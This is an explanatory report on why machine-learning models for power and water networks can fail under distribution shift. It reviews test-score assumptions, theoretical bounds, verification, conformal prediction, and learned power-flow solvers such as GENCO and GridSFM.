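# Why AI for critical infrastructure can fail outside its test conditions, and how testing can reveal it

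## What a test score says about an infrastructure system

GENCO is a neural network that calculates how electricity flows through a power grid. After further training on a 118-node test grid, its errors were 7.6 times smaller than those of a standard quick approximation. When Jolotia and Pareek (2026) lengthened twelve of the grid's lines tenfold in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, GENCO's errors rose to more than twice the approximation's.

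The model was the same in both cases and only the grid differed. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced a model's training and test data and the conditions in which people use the model. Data from the training conditions are called in-distribution, and data from other conditions are called out-of-distribution. Distribution shift can affect any system based on machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from examples.

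Whether AI works outside its test conditions matters most where failures do serious harm. The 2001 US legal definition of critical infrastructure, given in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the control of power grids, gas pipelines and water treatment among safety-critical systems, whose malfunction can harm people or the environment.

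### Four jobs for AI

One job is solving network equations. A power grid can be modeled as buses and lines. A bus is a node where generators, consumers and lines connect, and a line carries power between two buses. The power flow problem is to work out the voltages and the flow on every line, given the power that enters or leaves at each bus. Optimal power flow also chooses the generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost within the limits of the equipment. Exact programs solve both problems reliably, but a planning study may need thousands of solutions for different loads, weather and equipment failures. A learned solver imitates the output of an exact program with less computation per case. GENCO is also a foundation model, which means its developers trained it on a broad set of grids and intend people to reuse it on others.

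Detection software processes network traffic or sensor readings and raises an alarm when they resemble an attack, a fault or a leak. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) traces one such use, the automated scanning of security logs for anomalies, back to the 1990s. Forecasting models predict quantities such as tomorrow's demand for electricity or water, and operators use the forecasts to decide how much capacity to have ready.

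When AI is used for control, it proposes or directly sets generator outputs, pump speeds or switch positions. Control was the least developed of the four jobs as of 2024. Crichton and colleagues, who relied largely on US agencies' reports, found no explicit example of generative AI in the systems that monitor and run physical equipment. They found only limited use of older kinds of AI there, partly because operators feared errors. Researchers had tried many of the proposed uses only in laboratories or other limited settings, so test scores were the main evidence about them.

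### Where the score comes from

Developers start with a collection of cases, each of which pairs an input x with the correct outcome y. As Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe the standard procedure, developers divide the cases at random into three parts. They adjust the model's parameters on the training set, choose among candidate settings on the validation set, and keep the test set out of the process until the end. The test error of a model f is then an average over the n test cases:

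(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how bad each prediction is. The average estimates the expected loss over all the cases that the same conditions could produce.

A test score is a reliable estimate of later performance only if each test case is an independent draw from the conditions in which people will use the model. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". A random split ensures that the test cases resemble the training cases, but both can still differ from next year's conditions. The cases can also fail to be independent. Sensor readings five minutes apart are nearly identical, so a thousand readings from a few days carry much less information than a thousand from different weeks. Freiesleben and Grote point out that checking the assumption statistically takes vast amounts of data, and that developers mostly justify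 it from their knowledge of the field.

Even where the assumption holds, the score weights each condition by how often it occurs. Suppose a solver errs by 1 megawatt in ordinary hours and by 100 megawatts in hours of heavy stress. If one hour in a hundred is stressed, the average error is about 2 megawatts, which looks harmless. If one hour in five is stressed, the average rises to about 21 megawatts, even though the model is unchanged. If the test set has no stressed hours, the average is 1 megawatt. Reporting the worst error beside the mean helps a little. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) reports both for each bus, so large errors at a few buses stay visible. However, the worst error still reflects only the conditions in the test set.

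### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let p(x, y) be the probability of input x occurring with outcome y. It factors as either p(x)·p(y | x) or p(y)·p(x | y). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, sorts distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation p(y | x) between input and outcome stays the same. For example, a utility that forecasts demand from temperature faces covariate shift when summers get hotter. Demand at 41 °C may still follow the old relation, but if the training records stop at 38 °C, the model was not trained on any days that hot. Hotter summers that stay within the recorded range do less harm because they only make familiar hot days more common.

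Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while each outcome still produces the same kinds of input. It arises when developers fill a dataset with attacks to have enough examples, but the plant then runs for months without one. For example, a detector might flag 95% of attack readings and wrongly flag 1% of normal ones. On a test set of a million readings, half of them from attacks, it raises 480,000 alarms, and 99% are real. In a plant where one reading in 10,000 comes from an attack, it raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones per million readings. Fewer than 1% of those alarms are real, even though the detector's error rates are the same as in the test.

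Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) itself, so that the same input now has a different correct outcome. Rebuilding a network can cause it. If a single line connects a power station to a town that uses 100 megawatts, the line carries 100 megawatts (ignoring losses). With an identical second line beside it, each carries 50, although the station's output and the town's demand are what they were. The quick approximation in the GENCO comparison, which engineers call the DC approximation, makes the relation explicit:

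θ = B⁻¹p

The vector p lists the power entering or leaving at each bus, and θ lists the voltage angles, which determine the flows. The matrix B encodes which buses the lines connect and how readily each line carries power. Adding a line changes B, which changes θ for almost every p.

Whether a rebuilt network counts as concept shift therefore depends on what the model receives. If the developers include B in the input, rebuilding the network changes the input but not the physical law. LUMINA, another model that Jolotia and Pareek tested, receives no data on the lines' resistance or reactance, so lengthening the lines doesn't change its output.

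Real changes also combine the categories. After several hot summers, households buy air conditioners, so they use more power on a 35 °C day than they used to.

Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme case in which the inputs look exactly as before but every label has flipped, so no check on the inputs alone could reveal the change. Even with less extreme shifts, the National Academies report that it is difficult to tell with existing methods whether the training data cover a new input well. A model can therefore fail silently, giving a wrong output with no error signal or sign of low confidence. An exact power flow program, by contrast, reports when it fails to reach a solution.

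### Generalisation, robustness and transfer

Generalisation, in the strict sense, is low error on new cases from the training conditions. The ordinary test score measures it.

Robustness is how far performance holds when a named condition changes by a stated amount. Freiesleben and Grote's definition has four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes and a tolerance. A target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D if

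d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D

where do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier to the value m, d measures the change in the target, and α is the tolerance. For a grid model the target might be the average error in voltage angle, the modifier the length of certain lines, the domain any length up to twice the original, and the tolerance a doubling of the error. To call a model "robust" without these details is to leave all four blank.

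Robustness differs from an average because the inequality must hold for every value of m in the domain, so one bad value is enough to break it, however rarely that value occurs. But a model that is equally poor everywhere would also satisfy the inequality, so Freiesleben and Grote treat good generalisation as a precondition. Comparing the model with a baseline, a simpler established method run on the same cases, also helps avoid mistaking a uniformly poor model for a robust one. GENCO outperforms the DC approximation until the lines are about five times their original length.

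Extrapolation is the narrower task of predicting outcomes for inputs outside the range of the training data while the relation between input and outcome stays fixed. A model must extrapolate in record heat, but rebuilding an infrastructure network may also change that relation.

Transfer is the use of a model on a site, network or period that supplied none of its training data. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, the training grids have 30, 57 and 118 buses and the test grid has 500. The test is zero-shot, with no further training for the new grid. Training on several grids at once did not close the gap in accuracy. Controllers can also have difficulty with transfer. The National Academies describe a racing drone whose learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it after a small change to the track.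 More laps on the old track would not have revealed this weakness.

### Why the problem is acute in infrastructure

Dangerous events are rare in the records. On 28 April 2025, nearly 60 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. The last supplies returned after about 17 hours, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), which puts major outages worldwide at one or two a year, each with many interacting causes. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), an expert panel report published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the event to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections. Its summary names no AI system among the causes. But this was the first blackout in continental Europe's interconnected grid in which generators disconnected one after another as voltages rose, so a model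 trained on that grid's earlier history would have had no example of it.

An event may have been foreseeable even if the records contain nothing like it. UKERC argues that the conditions were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Engineers can work out from the physics what high voltage does to a grid, and can build test cases for events that haven't happened yet.

Networks also change constantly. A network's topology describes which parts are connected, including whether circuit breakers are open or closed. It changes whenever a crew builds something, an operator opens a breaker for maintenance, or a fault removes a line. Jolotia and Pareek add that the topology a model receives may be wrong, because operators partly estimate it from measurements.

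Operators' own actions also affect later data. Suppose a model forecasts a dangerous peak in demand and the operator pays factories to cut their use. The peak never comes, and the records for the next round of training show a hot day with moderate demand. Freiesleben and Grote note that retraining on such data starts the cycle again. Actions can also change the physical situation within minutes. UKERC reports that during the Iberian event, the standard steps for damping oscillations made the high voltages worse.

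Failures can also spread through an infrastructure system. In Spain, the disconnections and the rising voltage led to further disconnections, in a cascade that the trade publication Digital Substation reports lasted about 90 seconds. A test score adds up errors case by case, so it doesn't account for one error causing another.

Finally, engineers judge infrastructure by the worst credible event. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's view that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average-case accuracy, while people who build safety-critical systems worry about the worst case. The National Academies contrast a 5% error rate, considered excellent on a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards require of critical subsystems. This comparison is useful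 mainly for showing scale, because the first figure counts mistakes per image and the second counts failures of a subsystem.

The N-1 rule writes the engineers' view into law for power grids. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires operators to simulate a list of contingencies, such as the loss of one line or one generator. After any of them, the remaining equipment must stay within its operating limits. If even one contingency on the list would cause a breach that the available remedies cannot prevent, the grid is no longer in its "normal state". Suppose an operator uses a learned solver to screen 2,000 contingencies, and it classifies 99% of them correctly. It gets 20 wrong, and the operator cannot tell from the score whether those 20 include the failures that would overload the grid. They may well include them, because severe failures move a grid furthest from the conditions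 in the training data.

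## What theory guarantees when conditions change

A test score describes performance on the cases in the test set, while a theorem can also cover untested cases if its assumptions hold. An operator has to check those assumptions against the plant or grid before relying on the theorem.

### The guarantee behind an ordinary test score

The average error on a test set depends partly on which cases happened to land in it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how misleading that can be. If each error lies between 0 and 1 and the n test cases are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ

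true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose a detector misclassifies 1% of 10,000 test readings. With δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.012, so the true error rate is at most 2.2%, with 95% confidence. This holds for any detector at any plant. Similar results, called generalisation bounds, start from the error on the training set and add an allowance. The allowance is larger for more flexible models because they can more easily fit a training set by chance.

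The "true error" is the error under the distribution that supplied the test cases. If the plant replaces its sensors the next day, the 2.2% no longer applies, and the formula gives no replacement figure. To use the bound, an operator would have to know that future readings will satisfy the i.i.d. assumption. The National Academies write that theory built on a fixed distribution breaks down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

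### A bound for moving a model to new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for a model that developers train under one distribution (the source) and use under another (the target). It covers classification into two groups, such as attack and normal, or safe and unsafe. Let H be the set of classifiers that the training procedure could produce. For every classifier in H,

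target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The divergence d compares the source and target inputs by how often pairs of classifiers in H disagree on them. Two classifiers might disagree on 5% of the source inputs and 35% of the target inputs, a difference of 0.30. The largest such difference over all pairs is half the divergence. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

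Suppose a detector has an error rate of 1% at the waterworks where its developers trained it. Half the divergence between that site and a new one is 0.30, and the best joint error is 0.02. The bound is then

0.01 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.33

so the detector misclassifies at most 33% of readings at the new site. The real figure could be far lower, since the bound is only a ceiling.

The proof compares the detector with the best joint classifier. At the old site, the two disagree only where at least one is wrong. Their disagreement rate is at most 0.30 higher at the new site. The detector's error at the new site is at most the disagreement rate there plus the best joint classifier's error there.

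An operator can estimate the divergence d without knowing which readings at the new site come from attacks, by mixing equal numbers of readings from both sites and training a second classifier to tell which site each came from. If the best classifier of the appropriate kind is wrong 35% of the time, d/2 is 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.30. If it is never wrong, d/2 is 1 and the bound is useless, which could easily happen if the two plants' sensors have different ranges. Finding the best classifier is usually too hard computationally, so developers use a good one instead, which makes the estimate of d too low.

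The sum above omits an allowance that the estimate needs because the number of readings is limited. For a linear classifier with 99 inputs and 100,000 unlabelled readings from each site, this allowance is about 0.6 under Ben-David and colleagues' formula, more than the other three terms combined. With ten million readings from each site, it falls to about 0.07.

Nobody can calculate λ from unlabelled data, however much they have, because λ includes an error rate at the new site, and calculating an error rate requires the correct answers. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls the term "nonestimable". The 0.02 in the example is therefore an assumption about how similar the two sites are. If many readings that meant an attack at the old site are normal at the new one, λ might be 0.40, which would raise the ceiling to 0.71 even though the unlabelled readings would be the same.

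A few labels from the new site can limit the detector's error there more tightly than the bound does. If experts label 400 randomly chosen readings there and the detector gets 2% of them wrong, Hoeffding's inequality puts its error rate below about 8%, with 95% confidence. But if only one reading in 10,000 comes from an attack, the 400 readings will probably contain no attacks, and the result will mainly measure false alarms. Labelled readings can also go into training. If the training procedure gives the new site's error a weight of α, the maximum contribution from the difference between sites falls from ½d + λ to (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the example, equal weighting cuts it from 0.32 to 0.16.

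A better algorithm cannot remove the need for assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that without labelled target data, neither a small divergence nor the existence of a good joint classifier is enough by itself to guarantee that any algorithm will succeed. This holds even under covariate shift, where the relation between input and outcome stays the same. In the paper's simplest example, the source cases lie at odd multiples of a tiny step and are all labelled 0, while the target cases lie at even multiples and are all labelled 1. No input has two different labels. The two sets of inputs look almost identical to any threshold classifier, so one that is perfect on the source is still wrong on nearly every target case.

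The example is contrived, because physical quantities rarely alternate like that. An engineer who can argue that nearby inputs have similar outcomes has reason to trust a small divergence. That argument is weakest near a threshold, such as the voltage at which a protective relay disconnects a generator.

One popular remedy is to train a model so that its internal features look alike at both sites. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is small, but the model still fails on the target. The paper also proves that when label proportions differ between source and target, such methods cannot reduce the combined error on the two below a certain minimum. Attack detectors often face such differences in label proportions.

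### Predictions beyond the range of the data

When records stop at 38 °C, many different relations between temperature and demand can fit them equally well but diverge on hotter days. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states generally that no method that learns only from the training data can guarantee a low error in conditions those data don't cover, unless something else constrains the outcomes. A model's predictions in those conditions depend on its design and training.

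*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) analyzes ReLU networks, a common type whose units replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. It proves that as the input moves outward from the origin in any fixed direction, the network's predictions approach a straight line. The proof assumes a single hidden layer of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, but ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way in experiments. Outside the training range, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their predictions, and the networks often became linear close to the edge of the training data.

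As an idealised example, suppose a model fits y = x² perfectly for x between −1 and 1, then follows the tangent y = 2x − 1 for x > 1.

| x | True value, x² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

This model would score perfectly on any test within the training range. The error is tiny just outside that range and grows as (x − 1)². A power line's heat losses rise with the square of the current, so a solver that behaved this way would calculate them exactly up to the highest current in its training data, but underestimate them by 44% at three times that current.

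ReLU networks can extrapolate a linear relation. Xu and colleagues proved this for training data that surround the origin in every direction, and found much larger errors when the data covered only some directions. In the DC approximation of power flow, θ = B⁻¹p, the voltage angles θ are linear in the power injections p as long as the grid's matrix B stays fixed. A learned version might therefore extrapolate to higher loads. But in raw megawatts, the injections at a bus that always consumes power have only one sign, so the training data do not surround the origin. The angles are also not a linear function of B, so the result does not cover a rebuilt grid.

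Engineers can often supply the missing structure that a neural network needs to extrapolate. If the model in the table receives u = x² as its input instead of x, it only has to learn y = u. Continuing that straight line gives the correct answer of 9 at x = 3.

Xu and colleagues tested this idea on objects moving under gravity. The first network received each object's mass, position and velocity, and extrapolated poorly to masses and distances outside its training data. They then added an input for each pair of objects, calculated from one object's mass and the distance between the two, as in the law of gravity. This input contained no new information, but it left only linear steps to learn, and the network extrapolated better. Building the right operation into the network also improved extrapolation. On shortest-path problems, for example, a network that takes the minimum of the values from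 neighbouring nodes extrapolated better than one that adds them up.

Training data still mattered for networks with the right structure. Networks that learned to find the largest number of connections at any node had higher errors when they were trained only on rings or ladder-shaped graphs. For shortest paths, errors were lowest when the training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense. A grid is also a graph, so the variety of topologies in the training set probably matters for learned solvers too.

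To rely on physical structure, an operator needs to know which law applies, whether the model contains it, and whether something else determines the system's behavior in the new range. The equations for flow in a power line still hold at very high voltage, but in the Iberian blackout, generators disconnected as voltages rose. A model with the right line equations but without the generators' disconnection settings would make predictions as if those generators were still connected.

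### Equal scores from different models

Suppose a water utility always runs two identical pumps together, each delivering 50 litres per second. One model learns that total flow is 50 litres per second for each running pump. Another learns that it is 100 litres per second whenever the first pump runs, regardless of the second. Both have zero error on all the utility's records. If the second pump fails, the first model correctly predicts 50 litres per second, but the other still predicts 100.

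D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. The training data do not determine which of these models the developers get, and the result may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that set the network's starting parameters.

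Their clearest experiment used 50 image classifiers with the same design, data and training procedure but different random seeds. On the ordinary test, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Distribution shift commonly lowers average accuracy, but the wider spread is evidence of underspecification. The ordinary scores gave little indication of which models would do better on the pixelated images. A larger model trained on far more data did much better on the pixelated images, averaging 55.5% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, though the spread here was still several times that on the ordinary test.

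D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified neural network mathematically. For any one trained network, they could choose a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but barely changed the error of an independently initialised network, even though both had the same error on ordinary test data. Because the shift was chosen to harm one network, the result shows that such weaknesses exist but not how often a plant would encounter them.

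None of their experiments involved infrastructure, but the conditions that produce underspecification are common there. Operators run equipment in fixed combinations, and neighbouring sensors rise and fall together, so it is often impossible to separate one cause from another using the records. D'Amour and colleagues give a similar example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, case counts determine only the growth rate, which many combinations of transmission rate and infectious period can produce. Models that fit those counts equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

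An operator can check for this problem by having the developer train several copies of the model with different random seeds, then comparing their outputs under the conditions of concern. If the copies disagree, the training data did not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because several copies represent only a few of the possible models and may all make the same mistake. The remedy is to add information that rules out the wrong model, such as records of each pump running alone or a physical constraint. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not lower the ordinary test score.

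### Proofs over a stated range of inputs

Formal verification proves that a model has a certain property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tested. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied it to power grids, by their account for the first time. One of their networks predicts whether a 9-bus grid would stay within its limits after the loss of any one of six lines. Its inputs are the power from two generators and a wind farm, and the demand at one bus. It classified 98.3% of its test cases correctly but labelled 11 of the 1,174 unsafe cases as safe.

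The method uses the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off, and that the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed. A variable that can be only 0 or 1 represents each unit's state, and linear inequalities connect the units. Let y₁ be the network's score for "safe" and y₂ its score for "unsafe". Around an operating point that the network labels safe, an optimisation program then solves

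minimise y₁ − y₂ over all inputs within a distance ε of that point

If the minimum is above zero, the network labels every point in the region as safe. If it is zero or below, the program has found an input that changes the label. An engineer can run that input through an exact grid program and, if the network is wrong, add similar cases to the training data. Repeating the calculation for different distances gives the largest region where the label stays the same. For example, the operator might learn that the network labels every state as safe when generator 1 produces 50–100 megawatts and generator 2 produces 30–80.

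This proof concerns the network's label, which can be wrong. Proving that the grid itself is safe throughout the region also requires comparing the network with the exact physical model. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis could do this for the 9-bus grid because the DC approximation gives constraints that an optimisation program can handle.

The proof is also limited to changes in the four quantities that the network receives. If a crew removes a line, the network still gives the same labels and the proof about them remains valid, but some of the labels may now be wrong. To cover a new topology, the operator would need to use a network that takes topology as an input, or compare the network with the physical model again for each topology.

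Computation time is another limit. Each of the 9-bus network's 150 ReLU units can be on or off, which gives up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, although the program can rule out most of them without trying each one. On a laptop, the program took 5.5 seconds on average to find a region. When the researchers set 80% of the network's weights to zero and retrained it, the average time fell to 0.3 seconds and test accuracy fell to 97.8%.

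*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) extends this work by rewriting grid problems in the standard form that newer verification programs accept. It includes the network equations as constraints so that the programs don't search for errors at combinations of inputs that could never occur on a real grid.

According to the National Academies, verification methods can handle only networks that are orders of magnitude smaller than leading vision models, and scaling them up to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models is not feasible. This limit matters more for a grid foundation model such as GENCO than for a small classifier with four inputs. The National Academies also point out that real changes, such as a shift in the weather, are often hard to describe as a simple set of perturbed inputs. This is somewhat easier for infrastructure because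 engineers can state many of the relevant ranges in megawatts or volts.

### Intervals with a chosen coverage

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a model's prediction so that the interval contains the true value with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Suppose a utility wants 90% coverage for its peak demand forecasts. It takes 99 days that it did not use for training, records the size of the forecast error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 400 megawatts, the interval for the next day is the forecast plus or minus 400 megawatts.

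The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new day is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that reordering the days does not change their joint probability, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. So it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The argument holds for any forecasting model, although a poor model produces wide intervals.

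The 90% is an average over all days. If one day in ten is extreme, the intervals could miss the true demand on every extreme day and still reach 90%.

If the calibration days come from one distribution and the new day from another, the coverage changes by at most the total variation distance between them, as Correia and Louizos (2025) prove in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Coverage is the probability of one such event, that the interval contains the true value, so it cannot change by more than this distance. With a target of 90% and a distance of 0.15, the coverage is at least 75%.

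The loss is more serious when the target coverage is very high. If an operator asks for 99.9% coverage and the distance is only 0.01, the chance of a miss can rise from 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times the chosen rate.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measured the effect on Australian electricity data. They predicted transfers between New South Wales and Victoria from prices and demand at 3,444 time points over two and a half years in the 1990s. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target achieved 85.2% coverage. The shortfall came mainly from a long stretch in the middle of the period, when transfers were harder to predict. When they shuffled the same records into random order, which makes them exchangeable, coverage was 89.9%. The comparison is convincing because only the order of the data changed.

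Giving recent errors more weight restored most of the coverage. With weights that fell by 1% for each step back in time, coverage rose to 89.0% and the intervals widened by about 7%. When the researchers weighted the data in the same way to fit the forecasting model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the original ones.

Weighting works less well immediately after an abrupt change. For independent observations, Barber and colleagues show that the loss of coverage is at most ρᵏ, where ρ is the factor by which the weights shrink at each step and k is the number of observations since the change. With ρ = 0.99, coverage could fall by up to 37 percentage points after 100 observations and 5 points after 300, which is about ten months for a forecast of the daily peak. A smaller ρ makes this limit fall faster, but it leaves fewer effective observations and so tends to widen the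 intervals.

To use the total variation bound in advance, an operator would have to know the distance between past and future conditions, which Correia and Louizos call impractical to estimate from samples alone. The distance can also be misleadingly large. If every day next summer is hotter than any calibration day, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, even if the forecast errors stay the same. Barber and colleagues therefore give a tighter version that compares the errors instead of the full data.

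Two newer papers make such bounds more usable. Correia and Louizos use unlabelled data to bound the loss of coverage in classification, averaged over all possible coverage levels. They don't know the true label, but its score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all possible labels, and this gives them the bounds. The bounds can be loose, and the classification tests used images. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities that the error is below each threshold and is often much smaller. In one example, the older bound guarantees no coverage, while the new one supports an interval with 90% coverage as the sample grows.

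An operator cannot use either advance to determine how large the errors will be in conditions that have not yet occurred. A utility learns the true demand within a day, so it can correct its intervals as a heatwave goes on, but not in time for the first record day.

### What theory still lacks

To use any of these results, the operator has to specify what change to expect. The domain adaptation bound requires the divergence and the best joint error, verification requires the set of inputs, and conformal prediction under shift requires a distance. The National Academies list this as an open problem, asking whether an analysis of a system's task could "place bounds on the degree of distribution shift that the system will encounter".

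The National Academies also call for theory that accounts for harm. It would start from a set of scenarios, each with a severity, instead of a single average error, and require the risk to stay below a tolerance however often each scenario occurs. Existing work on distributionally robust learning partly addresses this by training one model to handle a range of distributions. Such a model may be so conservative that it performs poorly on all of them, so they suggest combining robustness with adaptation, for example by switching between models as conditions change.

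The theory also has a gap for predictions with many parts. A forecast of tomorrow's peak demand needs only one interval, but a power flow solver predicts voltages at hundreds of buses, and the errors in those predictions are related. If each of 500 buses has its own 99% interval, about five intervals will miss the true voltage on average, and those five may all be in the same overloaded area. The National Academies found no general method for representing or calibrating uncertainty over such complex outputs.

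Infrastructure engineers can supply some of the information the theory requires. An N-1 list contains the individual failures a grid must withstand, equipment ratings limit the power flows, and physical laws relate the failures to the flows. Engineers can use these to define a set of conditions for verification or a graded series of tests. It is much harder to set limits on a chain of disconnections like the one in Spain, or on how households will use electricity in ten years.

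## Learned solvers for power and water networks

### Power flow, exact and approximate

Four quantities describe each bus in a power flow calculation: the voltage magnitude v, the voltage angle θ, and the net active power p and reactive power q that enter the grid there. Active power does useful work, such as turning motors. Reactive power moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing net work, but it strongly affects voltages. Engineers know two of the four quantities at each bus and calculate the other two.

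| Type of bus | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Load | p, q | v, θ |
| Generator | p, v | θ, q |
| Slack (the reference bus) | v, θ | p, q |

The generator at the slack bus makes up any difference between supply and demand, including line losses, which depend on the answer. The unknowns have to satisfy two balance equations at every bus i:

pᵢ = vᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ (gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

qᵢ = vᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ (gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

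Here θᵢⱼ is the difference in angle between buses i and j, and gᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ come from the resistance and reactance of the lines. The left side of each equation is the power entering at the bus, and the right side is the power the lines carry away. Any difference between the two sides is a mismatch.

The standard exact method, Newton–Raphson, starts from a guess, calculates the mismatch at every bus, and uses the slopes of the equations to choose a correction. It repeats these steps until the mismatches are negligible, or reports that it has failed to converge.

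The DC approximation needs only one linear calculation. It sets every voltage magnitude to its nominal value, ignores resistance and replaces sin θ with θ, so the flow on a line is bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ). Replacing the sine overstates the flow by 0.5% when the angles differ by 10°, and by 21% when they differ by 60°. The approximation does not calculate voltage magnitudes or reactive power.

Optimal power flow minimises the total cost of generation subject to the balance equations and to limits on each voltage, each line's flow, and each generator's active and reactive power.

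Exact solvers can be slow, and their running time is hard to predict. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that solving optimal power flow on a 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid took 24 seconds at normal load and 83 seconds when the load rose by less than 10%. A learned solver takes about the same time for easy and hard cases because it always performs the same calculations. This makes learned solvers attractive for reliability studies, which can involve millions of cases.

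### GENCO, GridSFM and LUMINA

All three models are graph neural networks. Each bus has a list of numbers, which the model repeatedly updates using the lists of neighbouring buses. The same update rule works for any number of buses, so one model can run on many grids. *LUMINA* (2026), an early paper on one of the models, gives the aim as "zero-shot transfer and fast adaptation to unseen instances".

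Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) built *GENCO*, a single design for power flow, optimal power flow and state estimation (working out a grid's condition from noisy and incomplete measurements). GENCO computes trial voltages, calculates the resulting power mismatch at each bus, and uses the mismatches to correct the voltages over several steps. On a 118-bus grid with up to two components out of service, its mean mismatch was below 0.7% of the mean power at a bus. The next best learned solver, CANOS-PF, had mismatches of 4–7%.

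GENCO's smallest version solved power flow 28 to 29 times faster than Newton–Raphson on grids of 2,000 and 10,000 buses. On grids of up to 500 buses it was at most about twice as fast, and Puech and colleagues recommend the exact program for grids of that size. A larger version solved optimal power flow 15 to 81 times faster than an exact program. The comparison is fairer than most earlier ones because the exact programs could use all 84 cores of a modern processor instead of one. The DC approximation was about twice as fast as GENCO for power flow on the two largest grids, with similar mismatches in active power, but GENCO also predicts voltages and reactive power.

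GridSFM solves optimal power flow. Its neural network predicts only the generators' active power and voltage settings, and Newton's method calculates the rest. Bhan and colleagues trained it on 54 grids of 500 to 4,000 buses. On 10,000 new cases from the same grids, the generation cost of its solutions differed from the optimum by 2.45% on average. This tests how well the model generalises to new operating conditions, not to new grids, although Bhan and colleagues call the result zero-shot.

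A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, but the cheapest safe set of generator outputs can jump. The operating points that satisfy every limit may form separate regions, and a small change in load can move the cheapest point from one region to another. Bhan and colleagues therefore let GridSFM break the limits at a penalty during fine-tuning. They prove that the enlarged set of operating points is connected, but note that the best solution within it can still jump.

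In *LUMINA*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) compared eight neural network designs for optimal power flow on grids of 30 to 2,000 buses. Designs that treat buses, generators and loads as different types of component generally did best, especially at high load. On a 500-bus grid, a model pretrained on small grids reached the same level of constraint violations as one trained from scratch in 84% fewer training steps.

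*Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) presents a rival design, HH-MPNN. In Puech and colleagues' comparison on a 2,000-bus grid with single outages, the cost of HH-MPNN's solutions was almost exactly optimal, while that of GENCO's was 0.17% off. However, HH-MPNN's average line overload was more than a hundred times GENCO's, though both were tiny.

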